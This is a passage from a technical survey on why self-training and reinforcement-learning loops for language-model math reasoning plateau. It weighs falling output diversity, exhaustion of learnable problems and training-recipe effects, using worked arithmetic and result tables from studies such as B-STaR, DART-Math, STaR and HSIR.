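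Even with an answer key, a self-training loop can have little to learn from. A right-or-wrong mark carries one bit of information if the model has an even chance of being right, but only about 0.08 bits if its chance is 1% or 99%. If the model samples 32 answers to a problem and all are wrong, filtering leaves nothing to train on. The loop can therefore slow down because its problems have become too easy or remain too hard, even if the outside verifier is still accurate.

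## The view that the model's outputs become too alike

Some researchers attribute the plateau to falling output diversity. In their view, each round of self-training makes the model's answers more alike, until sampling many answers produces nothing that the model would not have written in one attempt. Once the answers agree, selecting among them does not help, even with a perfect verifier.

Agreement among a model's outputs is a sign of success on problems it has mastered, but it is harmful on problems the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 hard problems 5% of the time. With 32 samples per problem, the loop finds correct solutions to about 806 of them to train on. If training then makes the model settle on one fixed answer to each problem, right for 50 problems and wrong for 950, its single-attempt accuracy is still 5%, but the loop can find solutions to only those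 50 problems, however many samples it draws.

Variety among correct solutions can matter too. One method is enough for a problem the model can already solve, but a method it rarely uses on easy problems may be the only one that works on harder ones.

### How outputs narrow under a perfect verifier

Exact filtering leaves correct methods in their original proportions, as the derivation of ReST-EM showed. Any loss of variety among them must therefore come from a low sampling temperature, a limited number of samples or the training step itself.

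The effect of temperature is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model can solve a problem by two correct methods, and a single token decides which one it uses. It uses the more common method 90% of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T, which makes them about 23 to 1 at a temperature of 0.7. If training copies the samples exactly, the new model has odds of 23 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and sampling at 0.7 in the next round raises them again.

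| Rounds | Common method (%) | Rarer method (%) | Effective number of methods | Chance that 32 samples at temperature 1 miss the rarer method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 1.38 | 3 |
| 1 | 96 | 4 | 1.19 | 26 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 1.06 | 70 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 95 |

The effective number of methods is exp(−Σ q log q), where q is each method's share of the correct solutions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) uses this quantity to separate harmful narrowing from ordinary learning. When probability moves from wrong answers to right ones, accuracy rises, but the shares need not change. In the example, by contrast, accuracy stays the same while one method almost disappears.

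A higher temperature can undo this. After the first round, sampling at a temperature of 1.43 would bring back the original 90% and 10%. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely, which limits how far it can be raised. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) discusses earlier work that found that a higher sampling temperature in reinforcement learning delays the loss of variety but does not prevent it.

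Finite sampling can narrow the model's outputs even at a temperature of 1. If the rarer of two methods starts with a 10% share, it will be absent from a set of four correct samples 66% of the time. If the model then copies those samples exactly, it loses the method permanently. In the remaining cases, the method's share jumps to at least 25%, so its average share over many such problems stays at 10%, even though each problem drifts toward a single method. With n correct samples, the chance that two random solutions use different methods is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. Over three rounds, this average falls from 18% to 7.6% with four samples, but only to 16.4% with 32. Finite sampling therefore narrows the mix of two methods slowly in loops that draw dozens of samples, although it can still eliminate very rare methods quickly.

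The training step can make the imbalance worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyzes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group's average. All correct answers in a group get the same score, so a model that always uses one correct method does as well on the objective as a model that uses ten equally often.

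The updates are not indifferent, however, because a method that appears more often in the samples gets more of them. For two correct methods with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected change in log(p₁/p₂) at each step is

η A K (p₁ − p₂),

where η is the learning rate. The more common method pulls ahead, and the wider the difference, the faster it grows. A method with a probability far below 1/K rarely appears in the samples at all, so it has little chance of recovering. In a small simulation with three correct outputs that started out equally likely, GRPO settled on whichever one chance had favored. The formula treats each method as a separate option, whereas training a language model on one method also changes the probability of others, so it cannot predict how fast a real model will narrow.

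Other training choices increase variety. Removing duplicates gives a rare method more weight than its share of the samples, which may be why solutions became more varied in the first two rounds of Havrilla and colleagues' loop. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) added a DPO step to each round of ordinary self-training. In the first round, this step barely changed pass@1 but raised pass@10 and gave the next round more solutions to train on.

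### Nine rounds with B-STaR

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked the variety of a model's answers and the quality of selection for nine rounds, far more than most such loops run. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B for one pass on the human-written solutions in the MATH dataset. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 11,500 problems at a temperature of 1.0, and they trained it for 500 steps on solutions it had written. Each round continued from the latest model.

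The team compared two ways of selecting solutions. One used only the answer key. The other added a score from a process reward model, a separate model that rates each reasoning step, and kept solutions whose total score was above a threshold. A solution's step score was the score of its worst step. A solution with a wrong final answer could still be kept if its step score was high.

The team measured exploration by the share of distinct equations among correct solutions and by pass@K-S, the share of problems for which K samples include at least S different correct solutions. They measured exploitation, meaning how well the reward picks out good solutions, by Reward@K-S, the share of problems for which the S highest-scoring samples are all correct.

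When Zeng and colleagues selected solutions by answer key alone, the share of distinct equations fell sharply. Low temperature cannot be the cause, because they sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which does not change the relative odds of different solution methods. Pass@K-S, which measures exploration, rose at first and then fell. Adding step scores to the selection criteria largely prevented the loss of diversity. Reward@K-S, which measures selection, kept improving on MATH, so selection was not getting worse there. Zeng and colleagues suggested that the loop stalled because exploration had stopped improving.

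Their remedy, B-STaR, adjusts the temperature and the threshold before every round. It chooses the settings that give the highest average balance score on 600 training problems. If the loop selects n solutions to a problem, of which n′ are correct and different from one another, the balance score is

min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n.

Here n* is the target number of correct solutions per problem, which was six in the mathematics experiments. The first factor lowers the score when too few correct solutions are selected, and the second lowers it when wrong ones are included. Selecting two solutions that are both correct scores 2/6, or 0.33. Selecting 64 solutions of which 16 are correct scores 0.25, and selecting eight of which six are correct scores 0.75.

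B-STaR set the temperature to 0.5 for the first round and raised it to 1.1 by the fifth. It also lowered the threshold slightly, from 0 to −0.1. The table compares B-STaR with the same continuous training at fixed settings. All rows use the step scores.

| Settings | Pass@1, MATH (%) | Pass@1, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at temperature 1.0, threshold 0 | 23.2 | 46.8 |
| Fixed at temperature 1.1, threshold −0.1 | 18.2 | 40.4 |
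| Only threshold adjusted | 24.6 | 49.1 |
| Only temperature adjusted | 25.0 | 53.1 |
| Both adjusted | **27.8** | **53.8** |

Pass@32 on MATH also rose, from 62.6% with fixed settings to 67.2% with both adjusted. But the MATH results come from only 500 test problems, so each pass@1 score has a standard error of about two points. The 1.8-point gain from adjusting temperature alone could be noise, and the full method's 4.6-point lead is less than two standard errors of the difference. The seven-point lead on GSM8K is much clearer. With a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, B-STaR's lead over the best competing method shrank to 1.0 point on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K.

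The experiment only partly supports the diversity explanation. B-STaR began by lowering the temperature, which makes samples less varied, and a fixed high temperature gave the worst result in the table. Zeng and colleagues explain that a weak model needs a low temperature to produce enough correct solutions, while a stronger one needs a higher temperature to keep its solutions varied. Because the balance score combines correctness with variety, the gains do not show how much variety contributed by itself.

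### Entropy and the plateau in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own checked answers, though without separate rounds. Studies of it usually measure diversity by entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. For one token, entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. It is zero if one token has a probability of 100%, 0.33 if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 0.69 if two tokens have probabilities of 50% each.

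Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and programming. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. After 800 steps, both figures were above 90%. The researchers found that a simple equation fits the relationship between the entropy H and the score R on test problems:

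R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, the team fitted the equation to the first 36 steps and predicted scores over the next 200 with an average error of about one point. Three reinforcement-learning algorithms gave the same curve. On this account, the model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left. Cui and colleagues note that other work has found different patterns, so the equation may not hold in every case.

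The equation also doesn't show which change causes the other. Entropy falls when a model learns to avoid mistakes, so some of the fall is part of the improvement. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) supports this reading with evidence that falling entropy on incorrect answers early in training helps the model learn effective reasoning.

Entropy can also be a poor guide to performance. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), training runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy curves, but the larger batch performed much better throughout. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and compared its entropy with its average accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.09 on MATH problems, −0.89 on a programming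 benchmark and 0.63 on a test of instruction-following.

Changing the entropy directly is a better test. Jin and colleagues added a bonus for entropy whenever entropy fell below its starting level. With the bonus, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. A model can therefore improve without losing its entropy.

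They also found that taking more training steps on each batch of samples made entropy fall faster under standard settings. The extra steps raised scores on the training problems but added less than one point of average accuracy on mathematics tests, and pass@64 fell. Self-training in rounds often takes hundreds of steps on one batch, so it may be especially prone to this effect.

Cui and colleagues devised methods to preserve entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that contribute most to its fall. *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, reports that these methods outperform GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

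The strongest evidence that low entropy limits progress comes from a longer experiment. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 samples with GRPO. They compared ordinary GRPO with Entrocraft, which keeps entropy close to a chosen target. Training on answers that score above the group's average usually lowers entropy, and training on below-average answers usually raises it. Entrocraft therefore leaves above-average answers out of the update when entropy is too low, and below-average answers when entropy is too high. The table shows average accuracy over 32 samples per problem.

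| Accuracy (%) after | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GRPO | 75.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH, GRPO with Entrocraft | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO with Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

Ordinary GRPO improved little after the first 100,000 samples, while Entrocraft, which preserves entropy, kept improving. Repeated questions are unlikely to explain why GRPO stalled, because the training pool held 440,000 questions. Clip-Higher, an older technique that also preserves entropy, raised accuracy on MATH from 76.0% to 78.8% over the same period, so the continued improvement is not specific to Entrocraft.

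Even so, Entrocraft changes which answers the model learns from as well as its entropy, and either change could have helped. The best schedule also lowered the entropy target steadily, from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, so the model could keep improving while its outputs gradually became more alike. When the team prevented this narrowing by holding the target at 0.5, training became unstable after 200,000 samples and performance dropped.

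### Whether narrowing causes the plateau

If narrowing caused the plateau, accuracy should stall once correct answers become hard to find. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy and how hard correct answers were to find as they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. They made 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight samples per problem. The table gives averages for two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

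| | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| After 5 passes | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| After 20 passes | 37.7 | 70.6 |

About half of the fall in pass@256 came while pass@1 was rising quickly, and the other half after pass@1 had almost stopped rising. When the plateau began, the model could still solve three quarters of these problems within 256 attempts. Its success rate on the training problems kept rising after the fifth pass, from 69% to 77%, so it was still learning from its samples. But the improvement mostly stopped carrying over to new problems, which suggests overfitting rather than a shortage of correct answers.

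Restoring variety does not necessarily raise accuracy in a single attempt. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO to give more weight to correct answers that the model rarely writes. Across three models, this raised average pass@64 by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points compared with ordinary GRPO, but changed pass@1 by −2.0, +0.2 and −0.1 points. Chen and colleagues tested a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no correct samples. On OlympiadBench, it kept pass@256 at its starting level of 78.5%, but pass@1 reached 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

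The benefit of variety may take time to appear. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Entrocraft's lead on MATH grew from 1.7 points after 100,000 samples to 3.3 after 400,000. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found a similar delay in a different task, predicting text, with small models trained repeatedly on generated text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but dividing the same amount of data among four models gave the best average over ten rounds.

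*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) also used several models to preserve variety. Three copies of a model answered each problem and debated their answers, and a majority vote decided which answers to train on. Each copy trained on its own answers, so the copies became more different from one another. Other copies learned to criticize and revise answers. With Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on the easier MATH problems rose from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five. A single model trained on the same kind of data peaked after one round, and its responses became less varied.

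The critics and the debate make this comparison harder to interpret. After one round, three separately trained copies without critics scored 56.6%, no better than the 56.8% from three identical copies of one trained model. Growing errors in the vote could also explain the single model's decline, because there was no answer key.

The results from loops with accurate labels appear to conflict. ReST-EM reached a plateau on MATH even though pass@k had risen at every k. In Song and colleagues' experiment, true labels prevented the fall in pass@k. But Zeng and colleagues' model lost diversity when an answer key selected its solutions.

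The results conflict partly because the studies use different measures. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, so a model can lose nine of its ten correct methods for a problem without lowering the score. A count of distinct equations would fall. The rise in pass@k in ReST-EM therefore shows that correct answers had not become harder to find, though the range of methods may still have narrowed.

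Sampling temperature also affects how alike a model's outputs are. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a Qwen2.5-7B model had an entropy of about 0.47 on a set of competition problems at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.22 for its reinforcement-trained version. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 restored the original entropy. Comparing models at one temperature can therefore make a general rise in confidence look like a permanent loss of methods. This would tend to exaggerate narrowing, so it cannot explain why ReST-EM's pass@k rose.

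ReST-EM also restarts from the original model each round, but this may not protect variety. Zeng and colleagues compared three versions of the loop that used only the answer key. Pass@32 on MATH was 60.0% when every round restarted from the original model, 63.4% when each round continued from the latest model, and 57.2% when training also carried over the optimizer's internal state. With a standard error of about two points, these scores show no clear advantage for restarting. *Break Step* (2026) trained a fresh copy of the original model in every round, and all eight models it tested still lost variety in vocabulary. Those models wrote open-ended text, with a quality filter in place of an answer key. The runs also reused the same random seed for sampling, which may have sped up the loss.

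More of the conflict comes from differences in the number of rounds. Pass@K-S rose before it fell in Zeng and colleagues' nine-round run, whereas ReST-EM ran for only three rounds on MATH. Solutions in Havrilla and colleagues' loop likewise became more varied for two rounds before levelling off or narrowing slightly. A plateau in the second or third round can therefore arrive before correct answers become scarce, in which case something else must cause it. Narrowing is more likely to limit longer runs, where Li and colleagues found that controlling entropy kept accuracy rising.

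## The view that the learnable problems are used up

Most self-training loops reuse the same few thousand problems in every round. Some researchers think the model eventually learns all it can from such a set. It gains little from problems it already solves reliably, and problems it never solves produce no correct answers to train on. It therefore learns mostly from problems it solves only sometimes, and each round turns more of these into problems it solves reliably. Once none remain, the model stops improving, even with a perfect verifier and varied outputs.

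Zelikman and colleagues made this argument in 2022, when they introduced STaR. It applies most directly to STaR, which makes one unaided attempt per problem. Drawing many samples per problem lets a model solve harder problems, but not very hard ones.

### What 32 samples can find

If a model solves a problem with probability p, then 32 independent samples include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)³² and contain 32p correct solutions on average. The table applies these formulas to ReST-EM's procedure for mathematics, which draws 32 samples per problem and keeps at most ten correct ones. The last column gives the expected gain, (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)³²], under the generous assumption that one correct solution teaches the model to solve that problem every time.

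| Success rate | Chance of at least one correct sample | Average number correct | Average number kept | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 1% | 27.5% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27 |
| 10% | 96.6% | 3.2 | 3.2 | **87** |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 16 | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 28.8 | 10 | 10 |

The expected gain from training on a problem peaks at a success rate of about 10%. Problems near that rate have plenty of room for improvement, and sampling almost always finds a correct solution, so the first round uses up most of them. At a success rate of 0.1%, another round of 32 samples will probably find no correct solution. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 30 samples at a success rate of 10%, 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. The first gain can therefore be large and later ones small even when the verifier and the training work correctly.

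However, this arithmetic assumes that success rates on the hard problems stay fixed. A loop can keep going if practice on easier problems makes harder ones more solvable, and it runs out of learnable problems only when that stops happening. A problem whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 1% is still very hard, but the chance of finding a solution rises from 3.2% to 27.5%. Polu and colleagues saw this kind of progress in Lean, where the full loop proved statements that repeated searching without retraining did not.

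The training data can also be imbalanced. Without a cap on examples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies 90 times as many examples as one it solves 1% of the time. Further training can increase the imbalance. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a success rate of 50%, and half are hard, with a rate of 5%. The hard problems supply 9% of the correct samples. If a round of training raises the two rates to 90% and 6%, their share falls to 6%, even though the model has improved on both groups.

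A cap of ten reduces the 90-to-1 ratio to about 31 to 1, and a cap of one reduces it to less than 4 to 1. In the example with two groups, a cap of ten gives the hard problems 14% of the examples before the round and 16% after it, so their share no longer shrinks. But a cap works by discarding solutions to easy problems, so it cannot supply a solution to a problem that has none. A very low cap also discards different methods of solving the same problem. ReST-EM's score on APPS fell even with a cap of ten.

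### Sampling hard problems more often

The obvious remedy is to spend more attempts on the problems that need them. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began by measuring the imbalance in MetaMathQA, a public dataset that includes GPT-3.5's solutions to the MATH training problems. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and level 5 has the most problems. Yet 51.1% of the level 5 problems had no new correct solution, and only 10.5% of the solutions were for level 5 problems.

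The team then built two datasets of their own. For one, they sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions. For the other, the target rose in proportion to the share of attempts that failed, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest problems. A third dataset of the same size, about 590,000 examples, used the same number of attempts for every problem. A single fixed model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, wrote all the solutions, and the team trained four pretrained models on them once. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the problem mix but does not test repeated self-training.

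Favoring hard problems raised accuracy on MATH from 39.7% to 46.6% for Llama3-8B and from 38.7% to 45.5% for Mistral-7B. Both models scored about a point lower on the easier GSM8K. These two models gained an average of 4.5 points across six benchmarks, but DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B gained only about one.

Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, which would mean the problem set was limiting further gains. Increasing the number of examples from thousands to nearly a million added only about three points on MATH for DeepSeekMath-7B, compared with more than 20 for the weaker models. This is a different kind of exhaustion, in which the problems have plenty of correct solutions but training on more of them helps little. The team kept the problems fixed, so they did not test whether new ones would restore the gains.

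They also found that one solution per hard problem is not enough. When they made sure that every problem in the ordinary dataset had at least one correct solution, accuracy on MATH barely changed. The figures in the last column of the table above are therefore too optimistic for hard problems, which seem to need many examples each.

Producing those examples took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100, a data-center chip, and over 95% of the problems reached their targets. Few problems were completely out of reach, since the sampling model could find a correct answer to more than 99% of a set of 500 MATH test problems with enough attempts.

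Heavy sampling also makes the answer key less reliable for filtering out faulty reasoning. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem by sound reasoning once in 10,000 attempts and by a lucky mistake once in 1,000. About 10 of every 11 solutions that pass the check will be faulty. STaR had this problem at higher sampling temperatures, where the steps the model wrote for addition problems eventually became meaningless.

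### Showing the model the answer

STaR's hints, which show the model the correct answer to each problem it failed, are a cheaper way to reach hard problems. In theory, one hint can do the work of thousands of samples. Let x be the problem, r the reasoning and y the correct answer. If a loop draws unlimited samples and keeps only those that reach y, the surviving reasoning has the distribution

p(r|x) p(y|x,r) / p(y|x).

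By Bayes' rule, this equals p(r|x,y), the distribution of reasoning given both the problem and its answer. A model that used hints perfectly would sample from this distribution directly, no matter how rarely it solved the problem unaided. A real model given the answer in its prompt only approximates it.

The hints widened the training set on CommonsenseQA. Without them, Zelikman and colleagues obtained usable reasoning for 69.7% of the training questions. With them, the total rose to 86.7%, made up of 78.2% that the model solved unaided and 8.5% that it solved only with a hint. The rise in unaided successes suggests that training on hinted solutions also helped the model with other questions. On GSM8K, hints added almost no training questions, because being given the answer rarely helped the model work out how to reach it.

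When the model is shown the answer beforehand, checking its final answer no longer filters out bad reasoning. Faulty reasoning often leads to a wrong answer, which the loop discards, but a model that has seen the right answer can state it even if its reasoning doesn't support it. In one hinted response to a question about where a town's courthouse is likely to be, the model wrote that the capital city is the location of a state's capital and concluded that the courthouse is in the center of town.

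Training on hints made this worse. When the training examples had no hints, the model gradually lost the ability to use them, so the team included some examples with hints. The model then learned that the final answer always matches the hint. In one case it argued that a man could be waiting at an airport, then chose "train station" because that was the hint. Singh and colleagues rejected hints because of such false successes, and EvoCoT checks hinted reasoning before training on it.

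### Tail narrowing and partial hints

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, argue that self-training stalls mainly because of the imbalance between easy and hard problems. Problems that the model rarely solves, which form the tail of the distribution, disappear from the training data round by round, a process the researchers call tail narrowing.

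They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. The first iteration trained on human-written solutions and the later ones on the model's own. The models stopped improving after the third iteration. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the models performed worse after self-training than after training on the human solutions. The generated solutions were shorter than the human ones and came from easier problems. This comparison confirms the imbalance but does not show that it grows from round to round.

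When the model solves a problem less than half the time, their remedy samples more solutions with help. The model sees the answer, a full human solution, comments from the larger Llama3-70B-Instruct on a failed attempt, or the opening steps of a human solution, with more steps after each failure. The team compared these with up to 64 or 128 extra unaided attempts. Each table cell gives the percentage of training problems solved, then the average test score on the three sets, also in percent.

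| Method | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 52.6 / 21.5 | 68.6 / 36.9 | 79.8 / 52.2 | 61.9 / 25.2 |
| Up to 64 extra attempts | 77.1 / 23.7 | 86.4 / 38.2 | 91.5 / 54.0 | 82.5 / 28.2 |
| Up to 128 extra attempts | 80.7 / 23.8 | 88.7 / 37.6 | 92.2 / 52.4 | 85.1 / 28.3 |
| Answer | 99.0 / 23.4 | 98.5 / 38.7 | 99.5 / 53.8 | 98.3 / 28.1 |
| Full human solution | 99.9 / 24.3 | 99.8 / 39.1 | 99.7 / 53.7 | 99.7 / 29.1 |
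| Larger model's comments | 96.3 / 25.0 | 97.3 / 39.3 | 96.9 / **55.7** | 96.4 / 29.0 |
| Opening steps | 82.0 / **25.9** | 90.2 / **41.6** | 93.6 / 55.0 | 86.7 / **31.2** |

Every remedy beat the ordinary loop, which supports the view that missing solutions limit it. But solving more of the training problems did not reliably raise the test score. Answer hints covered nearly every problem but did only about as well as 64 unaided attempts, even though those attempts left 8% to 23% of the problems unsolved. Opening steps covered the fewest problems of the four kinds of help but gave the best score for three of the four models. With 128 attempts instead of 64, every model solved more problems, but the average score fell for two of them. Both drops came from MATH, where DeepSeek-Math-7B fell from 33.1% to 25.8%.

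The quality of the added solutions therefore seems to matter as well as their number. Ding and colleagues found that a model given a full solution tended to skip steps when writing its own. Some of the gain also comes from outside teaching, because every kind of help except the bare answer draws on human solutions or a larger model. Hints that give only the answer are the fairest test of whether the learnable problems are used up, since the ordinary loop already has the answer key. These hints raised the average score by 1.6 to 2.9 points.

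### Five rounds on medical questions

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran STaR and ReST-EM for longer than most comparisons do. They used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Self-training then used about 8,300 more questions with answers but no reasoning. The ReST-EM runs drew ten samples per question and kept every correct one, with no cap on the number kept from easy questions.

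The team's own method, HSIR, collects harder examples by reusing failed attempts. Among questions the model got wrong in all ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one failed solution that reached the right answer along the way. HSIR finds the step that states the correct answer, cuts off everything after it, and has the model give its final answer up to five times. It then adds the correct results to the training set. Because the model writes only a final answer, this takes about a quarter of the time needed to generate full solutions. A second step discards repetitive solutions, which it identifies by how similar the model's internal representations of them are.

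The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that the team trained for five rounds.

| MedQA accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | By round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.10 | 35.98 | 37.78 | 38.49 | Declined |
| ReST-EM | 38.10 | 41.63 | 42.81 | 45.48 | Declined |
| HSIR | 38.10 | 45.33 | 46.50 | 46.58 | Rose slightly |

STaR and ReST-EM improved and then declined. Zhong and colleagues suggest that both may have overfitted to easy examples. HSIR kept improving, but its gains shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.2 in the second and less than 0.1 in the third, or one of the 1,273 test questions. The team takes this as a sign that self-training has an upper limit. After three rounds, HSIR led ReST-EM by only 1.1 points, less than the standard error of either score. For the 7B model, the lead was a more convincing 3.5 points.

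Both parts of HSIR helped in the first round. Reusing failed attempts without the filter gave 44.5%, and filtering alone gave 42.7%. Ordinary answer hints gave 41.6%, the same as ReST-EM. The team ran this comparison for only one round, so it does not show which part prevented the later decline.

Reusing failures has a drawback similar to that of hints, because the answer key decides where the reasoning stops. In one example about the long-term treatment of gout, the model switched between options C and D. HSIR cut the text just after the model wrote that the answer was perhaps D, the correct option. With four options, a model that considers each in turn will often mention the right one by chance.

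Multiple choice also makes it hard to count how many questions a model has solved. A model that guessed at random would fail all ten attempts on about 6% of the 8,300 questions, or roughly 470. Qwen2.5-7B failed all ten on more than 500, although it did much better than chance overall. Many of its correct answers to hard questions may therefore have been guesses, and it probably preferred a wrong option consistently on the questions it always failed.

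Another experiment suggests that Qwen2.5-1.5B could still learn more from the same questions. Training it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for all of them gave 46.58% accuracy, exactly what HSIR reached in its third round. Starting from this newly trained model, one round of HSIR on the same questions raised accuracy to 50.9%, or 53.5% with preference training. ReST-EM reached only 47.2% from the same starting point.

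### Telling exhaustion from overfitting

When discussing small problem sets, researchers often confuse exhaustion, in which the model has stopped solving new training problems, with overfitting, in which it keeps getting better at the training problems but not at others. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting in ReST-EM because its training accuracy was still rising.

However, rising training accuracy does not rule out exhaustion. Suppose a model solves each of 60 problems half the time and never solves another 40. If training makes it solve the 60 every time, its average training accuracy doubles from 30% to 60%, but the model has solved no new problems. Researchers therefore need to measure both average accuracy and the number of problems solved for the first time in each round.

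The count needs a control, because repeated sampling finds some new solutions by luck. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 1%, three rounds of 32 samples each will still find a solution 62% of the time. The control that Polu and colleagues ran separates luck from learning. Changing the data or the training can also help distinguish the two causes.

| Measurement or change | If the problems are exhausted | If the model is overfitting |
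|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training problems | Levels off once the solvable ones reach 100% | Keeps rising |
| Problems solved for the first time | Fall to about zero | May continue |
| Accuracy on test problems | Levels off | Levels off or falls |
| Adding sound solutions to unsolved problems | Restores gains | Helps less |
| Training for fewer steps | Does not help | Helps |
| Adding new problems | Helps if the model can solve some of them | Helps |

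Overfitting can also use up the learnable problems. The model has never trained on solutions to the problems it cannot solve, so they are almost as unfamiliar to it as test problems. If further training stops improving its results on the test set, it will probably also stop helping the model solve the unsolved training problems.

STaR's run on GSM8K looks more like exhaustion, since accuracy levelled off with over 70% of the training problems still unsolved. In the reinforcement-learning run by Chen and colleagues, success on the training problems kept rising long after test accuracy had nearly stopped improving, which suggests overfitting instead. The STaR runs by Zhong and colleagues also do not fit simple exhaustion. STaR keeps at most one solution per question, so the size of its training set reflects the number of questions solved. Averaged over three models and two tasks, that set grew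 from about 6,100 examples in the second round to 6,400 in the third, while test accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.8%.

Running out of learnable problems also does not easily explain why a model loses abilities. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K using the iterated preference training of Pang and colleagues, then tested it on MedQA. Over three rounds, its GSM8K score stayed between 91% and 92%, while its MedQA score fell from 52.6% after the first round to 48.4% and then 41.3%. A lack of new problems would not have lowered the MedQA score. The same kind of training on examples selected with HSIR kept the MedQA score at about 53.5% in all three rounds.

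## The view that the plateau comes from the recipe

The plateau may come from the training procedure itself, which the explanations so far mostly take as given. A typical loop reuses a few thousand problems, trains for hundreds of steps on answers from an earlier version of the model, and throws away every failed attempt. If those choices cause the plateau, its early arrival is weak evidence of how much a model can learn from its own outputs.

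Liu and colleagues' EvoCoT experiments give this view some of its best support. Qwen2.5-7B got worse at mathematics under STaR-style fine-tuning but much better under reinforcement learning, which also trains the model on its own checked answers. The setup gave reinforcement learning an advantage, though, because the fine-tuning concentrated on problems the model had failed. Changing the recipe also doesn't always help. Havrilla and colleagues' models levelled off at nearly the same accuracy with PPO as with ordinary rounds of self-training.

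### From rounds to single updates

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards amounts to self-training with very short rounds. The model answers a batch of questions, a verifier grades the answers, the training program makes one or a few small updates, and the updated model answers the next batch.

The mathematics of the two procedures is the same at first. Let P(x) be the model's chance of solving question x, with p and r standing for probability and reward as before. The direction of change that raises P(x) fastest is

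∇P(x) = Σ r(x,y) ∇p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log p(y|x).

The last expression is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it from a sample. When the reward is 1 or 0, wrong answers contribute nothing and each right answer contributes ∇log p, which is the ordinary fine-tuning update. So if a self-training round starts from the model that generated the answers, its first step is a step of reinforcement learning.

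The procedures differ from the second step onward. A self-training round keeps training the model on the earlier model's filtered answers, so the target stays fixed. If the model solved a problem in six of 32 attempts, the round trains on those six solutions to the end, even if the model would by then solve the problem nearly every time. A problem that first becomes solvable at step 50 contributes nothing until the next round. With single updates, the mix of problems and solutions changes as the model does.

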